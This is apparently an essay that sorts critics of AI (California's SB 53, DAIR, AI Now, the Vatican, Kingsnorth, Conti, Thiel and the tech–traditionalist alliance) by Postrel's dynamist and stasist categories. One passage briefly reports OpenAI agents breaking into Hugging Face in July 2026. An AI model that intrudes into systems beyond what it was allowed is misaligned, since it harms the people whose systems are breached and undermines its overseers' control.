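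SB 53 follows most of that advice. It requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risks, and to follow that framework. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident. Developers must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use only internally. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement.

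SB 53 is a dynamist law on the four questions. It doesn't choose an outcome or require permission, and the developer decides when to release a model. Companies write their own safety rules, and anyone can compare them, so this comes close to Postrel's competing frameworks under one shared law. The state must also review the law's definitions every year, which allows for the possibility that legislators got them wrong. Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 1047, also co-sponsored SB 53.

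SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 dropped any power to stop a release, so a developer that has described a risk honestly and followed its own framework may go ahead. That is a fair tradeoff for ordinary dangers, because the public learns from each incident and can tighten the rules. But a requirement to report incidents within 15 days will reassure advocates less if they think the first serious failure could be too severe to recover from.

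## AI ethics critics: reactionaries, technocrats or neither?

AI ethics critics mostly write about errors that people have survived. Their cases include a hospital system that underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed, and a database that helps American immigration officers choose whom to arrest. People can still learn from failures like these, so the safety advocates' main argument for central control doesn't apply. If ethics critics are stasists, it must be for a different reason.

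Their opponents think the reason is dislike of technology. Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists "tech ethics" among the names for a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life". The Daily Economy's *The Radicalization of Modern Tech Criticism* accuses "neo-Luddite" critics of telling people to be content with the tools of the past, which would make them reactionaries in Postrel's sense. Adam Thierer, who recommended Postrel's book to Toner, accuses them of panic instead. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology. That definition covers justified responses as well as foolish ones, so it can't settle whether the critics have a point.

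### What ethics critics want

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, a year after Google forced her out. DAIR's *Towards truly community-centered research*, an illustrated booklet by Dylan Baker, sets out the institute's research philosophy under seven headings: community, trust and time, knowledge production, redistribution, accountability, interrogating power, and imagination. Baker argues that people with firsthand experience of technology's harms should lead the research into them. In Baker's view, workers who record unpaid overtime are researchers, and so are patients who compare notes online about a chronic illness. Baker criticizes academics who "parachute" into a community, take what people know and collect the credit.

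According to a flowchart in the booklet, readers may already be researchers if they are "experimenting with different things to see what happens", which is close to Postrel's definition of dynamism. Baker also presents the seven principles as questions, not rules, and expects DAIR to keep revising them. Like Postrel, DAIR's researchers think ordinary people know things experts don't. But Postrel would let people use that knowledge mainly through trade and enterprise, while DAIR wants them to have research money, a share of the credit and more power over technology companies.

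The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, is more concerned with the companies. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, say the question is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. They trace that power to about 2012, when it became clear that existing algorithms improved greatly with more data and computing power. A few technology giants already had most of both. They hired the researchers, and the field came to treat size as a measure of progress. New companies still depend on the giants for computing and access to customers. People often can't opt out when employers, banks or police use AI on them, and may not know about it.

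Brennan and colleagues also called AI a bubble with no profitable uses in sight and said it often failed at basic tasks. Models have become far more capable since they wrote that in June 2025. Their argument about power still holds, because a system that works well gives its owner more power than one that doesn't.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, treat "AI" as a marketing term for unrelated kinds of automation. They describe chatbots as machines that extrude plausible text without understanding it. They think the hype does harm because it lets managers replace skilled people with something cheaper and worse. They advise readers to ask what a system automates, how it was tested and who gains, to laugh at inflated claims, and to refuse products they don't want. They also support stronger unions and stricter rules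 on data and disclosure.

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes Bender as probably the person most responsible for the left's belief that language models are a kind of autocomplete. This belief is the weakest part of the critics' case, because people who expect a technology to fail will be badly prepared when it succeeds, including the workers whose jobs it can do.

### Being against "AI"

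Some ethics critics think their own side has been careless about what it opposes. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) takes its title from graffiti in Montréal, where vandals also defaced an AI research institute with a call to burn data centres. Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact, and Travis LaCroix, a philosopher, point out that posters at anti-AI protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water chatbots use, which are complaints about different things. A huge language model and a small statistical program can both help to detect breast cancer, but their environmental impacts are vastly different.

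Companies benefit from this confusion. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful to climate science are mostly small and unlike the models that fill new data centres. They argue that protest against AI as such repeats Huang's mistake and helps the companies by making their products look like a single, almost unstoppable force.

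They conclude that any policy meant to govern "AI" must fail, which goes too far. Drug laws cover both aspirin and chemotherapy and work tolerably well. But the argument makes it harder to prove that a critic is "reactionary", since someone can want chatbots out of schools and still welcome a better cancer test. Their main remedies are also rather dynamist. They would apply existing law on negligence, consumer protection, competition and copyright, and add laws against particular abuses, like the British one on models that generate child sexual abuse material. Under most of these laws, developers can release a product without asking permission but must answer for the harm it does.

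### Proof before release

AI Now's policy proposals are much closer to technocracy. The AI Now Institute (2025) wants companies to have to prove at every stage of an AI system's life that it works as claimed and does no harm, a demand it first made in 2023 with two other advocacy groups. The requirement would cover businesses that only use AI as well as those that build it. AI Now also wants independent outsiders to test models throughout. Under its proposals, nobody could use a foundation model (a large general model on which other products run) in power grids, military systems or nuclear plants until it had passed the traditional tests of safety engineering.

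Kessler made the same demand of the companies that sold breast implants. AI Now's version is broader than the licences Anderljung and colleagues considered, which were only for the riskiest models. Taken literally, it would require a dentist to show that a chatbot was harmless before using it to book appointments. The rule for nuclear plants is easier to defend on dynamist grounds, because trial and error works poorly where one error can be very hard to correct.

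But AI Now's researchers trust experts and officials less than technocrats usually do. They prefer simple bans to audits and risk assessments, which need a well-staffed regulator to enforce them and, in their view, have often strengthened the leading companies. Luccioni and LaCroix make a similar complaint, familiar to libertarians, about licences and computing thresholds, which a large laboratory can more easily afford to comply with than a small or open-source developer can.

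AI Now would also create councils of the people a system affects and give them a say in whether anyone uses it at all. Council members would know things about their own lives that no examiner could, which is the kind of knowledge Postrel wants society to use. But they could still veto someone else's experiment.

### Bans and refusals

The AI Now Institute would ban many uses of AI outright, including detecting emotions, denying health insurance claims, replacing public school teachers, making sexually explicit deepfakes, and setting prices or wages with surveillance data.

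A ban of this kind is less stasist in form than a licence, because everyone knows in advance what it forbids and nobody needs permission for anything else. But the bans differ in what they protect. The ban on sexual deepfakes protects people from what others might do with their image. The ban on replacing teachers protects an occupation, and it binds every public school even if some parents would like to try another way. It somewhat resembles the licensing exam that required Vidal Sassoon to demonstrate finger waves. The insurance ban is a closer call. Patients would always have a person to argue with, but they would never find out whether software could judge their claims more fairly than an insurer's staff do.

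AI Now's researchers also reject building ever larger models. "It is time to build", they write, "just not AI". They want to stop new large data centres until there are safeguards for local people and their electricity bills, a cause that some American voters took up in November 2026. This part of their programme sounds the most reactionary, but it doesn't call for a return to a golden age. Brennan and colleagues want good jobs, renewable energy and a technology industry with room for "complexity and emergence", a phrase that would fit in Postrel's own writing.

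The fourth question therefore doesn't make them reactionaries, but the first counts against them, because they have decided before the results are in that one line of experiment should end. They can reply that the public is paying for the experiment. Data centres get tax exemptions worth billions of dollars, and other customers may have to pay for the new power lines. A dynamist has good reason to object to those subsidies, and some free-market groups do. But AI Now wants more than an end to subsidies, which would still leave companies free to build large models with their own money.

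Bender and Hanna treat refusal largely as a choice people make for themselves. A reader who won't use a chatbot, or a school that won't buy one, gives the seller feedback. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 85 per cent of the visual artists polled refused to use generative AI at all. But refusal can become coercive even without a law. Writers have lost book deals on suspicion of using AI, and the accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other non-white authors.

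A gadget-loving "hard leftist" who writes for Aftermath replied to the Transformer article that every leftist they know is keen on high-speed rail or mRNA vaccines. That is a fair answer to the claim that the left hates technology, but it isn't evidence of dynamism, because a high-speed railway is as planned and fixed as Clinton's bridge to the twenty-first century.

### What the Luddites wanted

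Both sides in this argument use the word "Luddite", and both simplify the history. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and about 1816. Those in Nottinghamshire already worked on machines, called stocking frames. They objected to employers who paid less than the customary rate, hired people without an apprenticeship and made cheap, shoddy stockings. They often spared the frames of employers who kept to the old terms. In Yorkshire, however, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, wanted to get rid of the shearing frame because it could do their whole job.

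An essay in Salmagundi describes an old moral compact between owners and workers that fixed wages and employment. Many owners wanted to honour it, but they would have lost their business to competitors who bought the new machines. The workers had no legal union, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm called their machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities executed the movement's leaders.

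Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, reclaimed the name "Luddite" in *Blood in the Machine* (2023). In his account, the Luddites fought over who would control the machines and who would profit from them. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* applies this to AI and defines a Luddite as someone who won't let companies dictate on their own how society uses a new technology. An essay in Discourse Magazine objects that modern admirers read too much into the movement.

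Postrel took a less romantic view of the Luddites in August 2026, when she told Lindsey that they were not idealists and feared for their jobs. Like Merchant, though, she doesn't think they hated machines. Merchant thinks a threat to someone's livelihood gives that person a claim to a say in how employers use the machine. Postrel understands the fear, but in *The Future and Its Enemies* she sided with the authorities who protected the machines.

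The Luddites were largely reactionaries on the four questions. They wanted to keep customary wages and an inherited system of training that required newcomers to serve an apprenticeship before starting work. Merchant's modern Luddites still demand a say but have mostly dropped the inherited system. Calling an AI critic a Luddite therefore doesn't show that the critic wants to go back to anything.

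### Community models, competition and workers' control

DAIR proposes many small models as an alternative to the giant general model. In a post on DAIR's website marking the institute's second anniversary, Gebru describes a future in which many organisations around the world build models for particular tasks and the profits stay with people in many places. Her example is Lesan, a machine translation start-up run by Asmelash Teka, a DAIR fellow. Some people had advised him to close it because the big companies had models that supposedly worked for every language, but he carried on. According to Gebru, organisations like his do better than the one-size-fits-all models. MacArthur Foundation's *Building a more equitable AI design for underrepresented languages* describes DAIR's work with such groups, whose languages include Tigrinya, the mother tongue of about 7 million people.

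Nothing else in the ethics critics' programme is as dynamist as this. Many people try different things using knowledge that outsiders lack, and nobody needs a regulator's approval. Gebru made her comparison in late 2023, so it can't show that small models still beat large ones, but a dynamist doesn't need to know who will win as long as Teka is free to compete. Gebru's view that the profits from a language technology should go mainly to the people who speak the language fits less easily with dynamism. Tigrinya has millions of speakers in more than one country, and somebody would have to decide who could license it on their behalf. A company would then need the licensor's permission to train on Tigrinya text.

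The AI Now Institute's competition policy has a dynamist aim and fairly technocratic means. The institute wants to bar cloud companies from the market for foundation models, bar the makers of those models from other AI markets, and stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. Regulators would review partnerships between tech giants and start-ups in advance. As evidence, Brennan and colleagues mention that the chip designer Arm flourished on its own after Nvidia's attempt to buy it collapsed, though that is only one example.

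These rules would break up concentrated power, and Postrel's argument about dispersed knowledge gives some reason to want that. But they would also stop Google, Microsoft and Amazon, some of the few companies rich enough to challenge OpenAI, from building foundation models, and officials would decide which firms may try what. AI Now's plan to make every foundation model work on any company's cloud is more like Postrel's shipping container, a standard that lets people combine things as they please.

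Andrea Dehlendorf, who wrote AI Now's proposals on labour, argues that people who use a technology at work understand its limits best. Her example is the hospital software that underestimated how sick patients were. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, stopped its introduction and made the company set up a committee to oversee it. If Dehlendorf's account is right, this is an excellent example of workers using tacit knowledge to correct a plan from above. It is the reverse of the 1910 railway case, in which an eloquent outsider defeated the people who ran the trains. The decision was also local, so another hospital could try the same software and get a different result.

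The argument is weaker when workers use their power to protect the job itself. Nurses in Los Angeles won a promise from the University of Southern California's hospitals not to replace them with AI. They know more than managers about patient care, but they also have a stake in whether AI replaces them. Postrel reminded Lindsey that Adam Smith had worried about guilds and regulations that stopped people from moving between jobs. She added that rules meant to make things fairer often stifle people's ambitions. A union contract does less damage than a guild with legal privileges, because it binds only one employer and expires. A state law with the same terms would be much closer to a guild's privileges.

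### TESCREAL

Many ethics critics don't accept that safety advocates and accelerationists are on opposite sides. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres invented the word TESCREAL for what they think both camps have in common. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These are overlapping movements whose members have variously hoped to improve the human body, merge with machines, settle space, reason better, calculate how to do the most good and protect the distant future. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*.

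In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, presented by DAIR, Gebru and Torres ask why so many people want to build AGI. They argue that much of the motive comes from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and its dream of a superior kind of human being. Accelerationists expect AGI to bring utopia, and safety advocates expect either utopia or extinction. On their account, both groups believe in the same imaginary machine and draw money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

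The two groups do have a shared history. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and people who worried about AI risk helped to found or staff several of the leading laboratories. Apart from this history, Gebru and Torres argue on engineering grounds that a translation program can be tested because engineers know what it is for, but that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. They want researchers to work on well-defined tasks instead. Safety advocates make a similar point when they complain that tests of frontier models are immature.

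The main objection to the label "TESCREAL" is that it hides a real disagreement. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. MIRI wants a halt, while Andreessen wants to build faster. They disagree about who should decide and whether developers need permission, which is probably the most important difference in AI policy. Their shared intellectual roots don't make them allies. The link to eugenics also isn't evidence about whether AGI would be dangerous, because an idea's origin doesn't show that it is false.

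Postrel's grouping of Buchanan with Rifkin is open to the same objection, but those two signed the same letter against a trade agreement. A grouping is useful if it predicts what people will do, and TESCREAL predicts who will talk about superintelligence much better than who will support a law. Accelerationists also lump different critics together. Pirate Wires' *Robots Are Racist* (2023) put "AI ethicists" in the same group as Yudkowsky, although most AI ethicists reject his fears.

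Luccioni and LaCroix have a related theory that the heads of AI companies encourage fear of extinction because a product that could end civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable. They also think that talk of "rogue" agents helps companies avoid blame. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, in July 2026, people discussed the agents' strange behaviour more than OpenAI's poor security. The point about blame is good, and ordinary liability law would deal with the problem. The theory about motives explains company publicity better than it explains MIRI, whose treaty would end the companies' most ambitious work.

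### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists known for attacking AI hype, are harder to place. Brennan and colleagues thank Narayanan, among others, for contributions and feedback, but his 2025 essay with Kapoor, "AI as Normal Technology", doesn't reject large-scale AI or predict its failure. It compares AI to electricity, which took several decades to transform industry because owners first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, with people remaining in control, and they think fear of a sudden superintelligence is a bad basis for policy.

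They therefore oppose nonproliferation. Like Toner, they think it would need intrusive enforcement. They also think it would concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of the few trusted systems failed. Instead, they want resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. Governments would strengthen defences outside the models, protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports, and encourage competition and open models. Their proposals even include competing regulators, which is very close to Postrel's fifth rule.

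Toner's adaptation buffer leads to much the same policies, although she takes the danger from superintelligence more seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor are dynamists on the four questions because they leave the outcome open, spread decisions widely and do not call for a general licence. Their example shows that a critic of AI hype need not be hostile to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism, however, depends partly on the kind of rules Postrel dislikes. One reason they expect AI to spread slowly in dangerous fields is that regulators and safety standards already hold it back, as they do with new medical devices. If governments removed those checks, or companies found ways round them, people would have less time to adapt than the essay assumes. Narayanan and Kapoor can do without a licensing agency for AI partly because hospitals, airlines and power companies already need permission for much of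 what they do.

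## Religious and traditionalist critics: are they reactionaries?

Postrel does not count religion as stasist. In a 1996 speech, later worked into her book, she listed religion and the family among the "spontaneous orders" that keep changing without anyone in charge. Mars Hill Audio, a Christian audio journal, reprints the passage with a reply by Paulina Borsook, a critic of Silicon Valley's libertarians who calls herself a Luddite. Borsook argues that Postrel ignores the stable things that make experiments possible, such as public sanitation and the laws that let women own property. Many religious critics of AI would add the family and the habit of thinking for oneself to that list.

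A religious critic may want a moral limit on what people do with AI, or may want to keep or restore a way of life that technology threatens. These aims are easy to confuse, but only the second makes someone a reactionary in Postrel's sense. A critic with that aim has a picture of how people ought to live and judges each new machine by whether it fits. A moral limit rules out particular acts and leaves everything else open. Free societies ban slavery and the sale of kidneys, for example, even though these bans prevent some profitable experiments.

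### What the Vatican asks for

Two Vatican departments set out the Catholic Church's view of AI at length in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved. They treat intelligence as part of how God made people in his own image, and technology as a legitimate use of it. They expect AI to help doctors make diagnoses, for example, but not to replace a patient's relationship with a doctor. According to *The Vatican speaks out*, a summary by the news agency 9colonne, the Church objects to treating AI as a person, deifying it, or using it in place of human contact.

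The Vatican argues that engineers judge a machine's intelligence by the tasks it completes, whereas human intelligence belongs to a living body, grows through relationships and seeks the truth, so a system could beat people at every test and still not be a person. This argument therefore holds up better than Bender's, which gets weaker each time a model improves, but it is also harder to test.

The Vatican wanted governments to regulate AI, keep people responsible for what it does, and ban weapons that choose whom to kill. It also took seriously researchers' warnings that such weapons could threaten humanity's survival. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, pointed out that the press focused on regulation, though much of the Vatican's note on AI is about what a human being is.

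The Vatican's method is surprisingly similar to Postrel's. Nobody can always predict what a use of AI will do, so the Vatican wants people to judge each use in its own setting and respond as the effects become clearer. It wants everyone, from individual users upwards, to respond at their own level, following the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, under which a higher authority should not take over what individuals, families or local bodies can do for themselves. Postrel's wish for rules that "govern the appropriate level of life" expresses nearly the same idea.

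Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII wrote *Rerum Novarum*, his 1891 letter on factory workers, during one industrial revolution, and the new pope saw AI as part of another. Leo XIII defended private property, fair wages and workers' associations, and did not call for the factories to close. In November 2025 Leo XIV wrote that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation, and asked people who build AI to use moral judgment. Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, which he later deleted.

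Leo signed his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* and published it ten days later, on 25 May 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch, and the Vatican had been talking to technology executives for nearly a decade, although the headline of the American bishops' conference's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) sounds like a call for a halt. A Catholic scholar interviewed for the National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’* called the encyclical "not an anti-technology document". Another thought Leo wanted people, especially powerful ones, to ask whether AI makes communities more just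 or helps some people exclude and control others.

Free-market readers disagree about whether Leo is on the planners' side. The Acton Institute, which defends free markets on religious grounds, says the encyclical warns against what Hayek called the fatal conceit, the belief that a few clever people can redesign society. Leo praises what the technology industry can do but criticises the hope that technology alone can bring salvation on earth. A writer for the Mercatus Center, another free-market institute, objects that Leo also wants more state oversight and markets deliberately shaped to protect workers and the poor. In the writer's view, Leo confuses moral ends with the economic means of reaching them. Both readings can be right, since someone can distrust engineers who want to remake humanity and still have too much faith in officials.

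ITIF's *Vatican's AI Monopolies Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026), from a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, raises a more awkward problem. Leo affirms subsidiarity but wants international rules for AI, and ITIF asks why markets and national laws would not be enough. A Catholic answer is that a higher body may act when lower ones can't, and a small country can't do much about a model that a Californian company sells everywhere. But the principle of subsidiarity can't settle the factual question of whether large countries also need help from a higher body.

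In The Lamp's *We Have to Do It Ourselves*, a Catholic critic complains that Leo asked for too little. If people may still let computers read, write and think for them, he wonders what the glory of being human amounts to. His wife pointed out that Leo could have restricted AI in Catholic schools. This stricter demand is easier to reconcile with Postrel's views than international regulation is, because it would bind only families that choose a Catholic school, just as Bob Jones University's code binds only its own students.

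On the four questions, the Vatican is mostly not stasist. It doesn't fix an outcome, it wants decisions made at every level of society, and *Antiqua et Nova* proposes no general licence. The international rules could be technocratic, depending on what they require. The Vatican is certainly not reactionary. The Catholic Herald (2026) reported that even *Le Monde*, the secular French newspaper, presented Leo as wanting moral and political judgment to govern technology, not as an opponent of modernity.

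### Southern Baptists and original sin

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution on AI at its annual meeting in June 2023. The delegates resolved that Baptists should approach the technology with hope, neither fearing it nor embracing it uncritically, and should help to shape it before it changed their churches. They affirmed that people have value because they bear God's image, whatever they contribute to society. They also asked industry and government to develop and regulate AI with great care, and asked users not to deceive anyone with it.

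The resolution proposed no agency, licence or ban, so there is little to classify except its attitude, which is neither technocratic nor reactionary. It is also a bit weak as a commitment, because almost any AI company could promise to take great care.

A religious conservative gives a stronger argument for limits in The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI*. The essay argues that people are prone to rebel against God, and that machines made by people may inherit their flaws and pursue bad goals with superhuman ability. The American founders limited government because men are not angels, and the essay asks for limits on AI for the same reason. This is the safety advocates' alignment problem in theological language. The argument supports checks on power rather than a return to the past, and it applies equally to whoever does the checking.

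### Kingsnorth's refusal

Paul Kingsnorth is much closer to the reactionaries Postrel described, and he partly accepts the label. He is an English novelist and former environmental campaigner who moved to rural Ireland and joined the Orthodox Church in 2021. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he argues that money, state power and technology have merged into a single system, the Machine, that uproots people from nature, culture and God. He thinks healthy cultures rest on past, people, place and prayer, and that the Machine offers science, the self, sex and the screen instead. He also takes seriously the idea that the people building AI are summoning a spiritual power as well as inventing a tool.

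Kingsnorth calls his politics "reactionary radicalism", a phrase he borrows from the sociologist Craig Calhoun, who studied the English artisans of the Luddites' time. It means defending or rebuilding a moral economy around the four things he values. He extends Schumacher's complaint about modern transport to most of modern life.

His ideal is an inherited way of life, which is the reactionary answer to the fourth question, but his answers to the other three are not stasist. He doesn't want an agency or a treaty to impose this life on anyone. He recommends that people set their own limits, such as refusing a smartphone or never using AI, and he admires those who go further and leave the digital world altogether. A village of such people would be one more experiment whose results its neighbours could observe.

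Postrel's category of reactionaries combines an ideal with a wish to control others, and Kingsnorth has mainly the ideal. He would threaten dynamism only if he gained power and used it. His difficulty is practical, since refusing the device gets harder as banks, schools and employers come to assume that everyone has one.

### Conti's case for rejection

Gregory Conti, who teaches political theory at Princeton, treats that difficulty as a reason for legal limits. In *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (Compact, July 2026), he tells conservatives to oppose AI as it already is, whatever it may become. Until a few years ago, only people could use language. Now nobody can be sure that a person wrote a letter or a book, a loss Conti considers greater than any economic one. Someone who found a dead grandmother's letters, for example, would be crestfallen to learn that she had had access to Gemini.

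Conti wants to end the pursuit of superintelligence and limit the spread of "anthropomorphic" AI, which imitates human personality and competes with human writers and artists. He opposes letting the technology develop and regulating it later. Conservatives don't believe that regulators are competent or impartial, so he thinks it would be inconsistent for them to rely on future guardrails. He calls instead for "rejection, not regulatory fiddling". *Conservatives Must Resist AI Accelerationism*, an earlier article in the same magazine, Compact, asked for much less. It opposed a federal plan to stop states from regulating AI, and cited George W. Bush's 2008 law against genetic discrimination as a model of a narrow rule.

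Conti wants to keep the way of life of present-day America, not that of a village. He compares a society to a house, which can take a new roof or wing over the years but can't survive being burned down overnight and replaced. He rejects degrowth, the idea that rich countries should shrink their economies, and calls the usual environmental complaints about AI overblown. He also defends capitalism and argues that AI could end it, because if machines did nearly all the work, most people would live on government payments instead of market wages. He would prefer an economy in which as many people as possible own property.

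Conti disagrees with Postrel most sharply about uncertainty. He says that choosing between two doors with no idea what is behind them is not liberty, so a democracy that values freedom must prevent abrupt technological change. Postrel also assumes that people can't know what lies ahead, but she concludes that they should be free to try things. Conti is right that people need something to rely on when they choose a career or raise a child, but he wants stable technology to provide it. Postrel relies instead on stable rules, which include commitments that people can count on.

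Conti's best argument is that when enough people adopt a technology, those who would rather not use it can lose that choice. Fifteen years ago only a third of American mobile phone owners had a smartphone. Today many jobs and universities effectively require one, though Congress never passed a law about it. The legal scholar David Grewal uses the term "network power" for a new standard's ability to eliminate the alternatives even if most people preferred them. Conti has seen this happen in his own work. So many students cheat with AI that he considers it pointless to assign papers, and honest students have lost the chance to have a specialist assess their considered thinking.

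This is a problem for Postrel, because her dynamism depends on people being able to leave one arrangement for another. But it isn't enough to justify a ban. Telephones and literacy also became hard to live without, and a rule against every such technology would have stopped both. Universities can also experiment with supervised writing, which would save part of what Conti values, though not the long essay a student works on for weeks.

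Conti is a moderate reactionary in Postrel's sense. He has decided in advance that superintelligence should not exist, he wants the state to enforce this, and his ideal is an inherited way of life. His proposals would be hard to enforce because the regulators he distrusts would have to decide which chatbots are too human and which writing tools compete with authors. The ban on cloning people, which he offers as a precedent, is far easier to apply because it is obvious what a clone is.

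### The futurist's reply

James Pethokoukis, an economic policy writer who wrote *The Conservative Futurist*, answered Conti the following month in *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI* (2026). In his summary for Faster, Please!, he says that people still prize art made by people and that schools can solve their problems with AI, which could also be an excellent tutor. He adds that human effort has kept its value through 250 years of new machines, and that economists who consider scenarios of very rapid progress still expect plenty of work for people. He thinks Conti, like many technologists, underestimates how much the physical world will slow AI down.

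The reply is convincing on jobs, where Conti relies heavily on the boasts of AI executives, but less so on trust. People prize human writing, which is exactly why it bothers Conti that they can no longer recognise it.

Pethokoukis also denies that conservatives have to dislike change. His hero is Ronald Reagan, who loved to quote Thomas Paine's line that "we have it within our power to begin the world over again". Paine wrote *Rights of Man* against Edmund Burke, and Conti quotes Burke on the danger of breaking the chain between generations, so Pethokoukis and Conti are continuing an argument from the 1790s. But one of Pethokoukis's examples of Reagan's faith in technology is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a federal programme to build a shield against nuclear missiles. That was technocracy, with a goal fixed in advance and a government department in charge, so Reagan's support for it shows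 that a conservative can love the future without being a dynamist.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, uses Christian scripture to argue against restraining AI. In the New Testament the Antichrist is a deceiver who comes before the end of the world, and a long tradition imagines him as a ruler of the whole earth. Thiel told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in June 2025 that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk. Frightened people would then accept a world government that promised peace and safety, and that government would stop science.

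Thiel developed this in private lectures in San Francisco that began in September 2025, and recordings soon leaked. According to *AI ‘optimists’ who are down on us* (Brin, 2025), Thiel's candidates for the role included Yudkowsky, because he supports moratoriums on AI, Bostrom, because he warns of how AI could fail, and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, because she seems to favour global governance. David Brin is a science fiction writer who detests Thiel's politics, so his account is hostile.

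Toner and even Bostrom share this familiar worry, though without the theology. Thiel is right that existential risk makes an unusually good excuse for absolute authority, since almost any measure looks mild compared with extinction.

Thiel treats any restraint as the start of a world state. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and no world government followed. MIRI's treaty would need far more intrusive inspection, so the danger is greater, but that is a reason to look hard at who controls the inspectors. Douthat also pointed out to Thiel that an Antichrist might welcome the tools Palantir had already built. Brin similarly objects that Thiel's preferred alternative is rule by unaccountable billionaires. If Brin is right, Thiel is a poor guide to dispersing power, even though he opposes central control of AI.

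Thiel's argument is only one Christian view of world government. ITIF quotes Pope Pius XII, who said decades ago that "an effective political world organization" fits the Church's traditional doctrine. Leo's call for international rules on AI follows that tradition. Christians read the same scriptures and reach opposite conclusions about a treaty, so we can infer very little about whether someone is a stasist from the fact that their argument is religious.

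### The alliance of technologists and traditionalists

For a few months in 2025, some American conservatives thought that people like Thiel and people like Conti could work together. Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and the head of Google had stood behind Donald Trump at his inauguration in January. The next month Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, gave a talk proposing an alliance between technology and the family. She argued that both had the same opponent, an overbearing state, and that technology could let parents work from home and give every child a patient, knowledgeable tutor.

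R. R. Reno, editor of the conservative religious magazine First Things, made the traditionalists' case there in *A New Fusionism*. He shared his new allies' contempt for the liberal establishment but rejected much of what they believed. He thought that Andreessen's manifesto, with its talk of overcoming nature, resembled Gnosticism, an ancient heresy that despised matter, and that screening embryos for intelligence was immoral. He also used Hayek's argument about knowledge to defend tradition. In his reading, no reformer can know enough to redesign the family, and tradition contains knowledge that people have built up over generations.

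This is a dynamist argument for tradition, and a good one as long as people remain free to try alternatives. If the law protects a custom from competition, nobody learns whether the custom still works.

City Journal compared the alliance to the "fusionism" of the Cold War, when libertarians and traditionalists put up with each other because both opposed communism. The alliance's obvious weakness was that its common enemy, "woke progressivism", had nothing to do with AI. Mead quotes Vice President J. D. Vance, who called himself a proud member of both groups and told a summit that they don't have to conflict. Andreessen's firm sponsored the event and called it the American Dynamism Summit, but the firm uses "dynamism" for companies that serve the national interest, which is not Postrel's meaning.

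By September the two groups were openly in conflict. UnHerd (2025) described an intense struggle over technology at that month's National Conservatism conference in Washington, where Senator Josh Hawley told the audience that Americanism and the "transhumanist revolution" could not coexist. Soon afterwards some religious leaders joined AI researchers in signing a statement against superintelligence.

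The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* declared the alliance over in the summer of 2026. It attributes the split to a disagreement about what a person is. Traditionalists think that people are finite, belong to particular families and places, and need work that gives them dignity, while the people selling AI promise that anyone can become anything. More practically, the essay says the alliance failed because the technologists got what they wanted from the government and the traditionalists didn't. The administration tried repeatedly to stop states from putting even mild limits on AI, while access to abortion pills widened and online gambling spread.

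The essayist once heard a prominent investor predict that AI would create a flood of small businesses, and chased after him to ask what kind. The investor looked blank, then said he meant AI replacements for call centres. The essayist points out that a single mother who loses her call-centre job needs another one now and can't wait for a basic income that may arrive around 2040.

The practical explanation is more convincing than the philosophical one. Reno knew in early 2025 that he and Andreessen disagreed about human nature, and he thought the alliance was worth having anyway. Then AI policy forced the government to choose between the two groups, and it chose the technologists. The New Atlantis regretted losing a middle way between "reactionary anti-tech activism" and unlimited enthusiasm, in which society would direct innovation toward chosen goals such as curing cancer. It did not want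 the government to return to the past. In Postrel's terms, that is a technocrat's hope, though The New Atlantis is one of the technology industry's most traditionalist critics.

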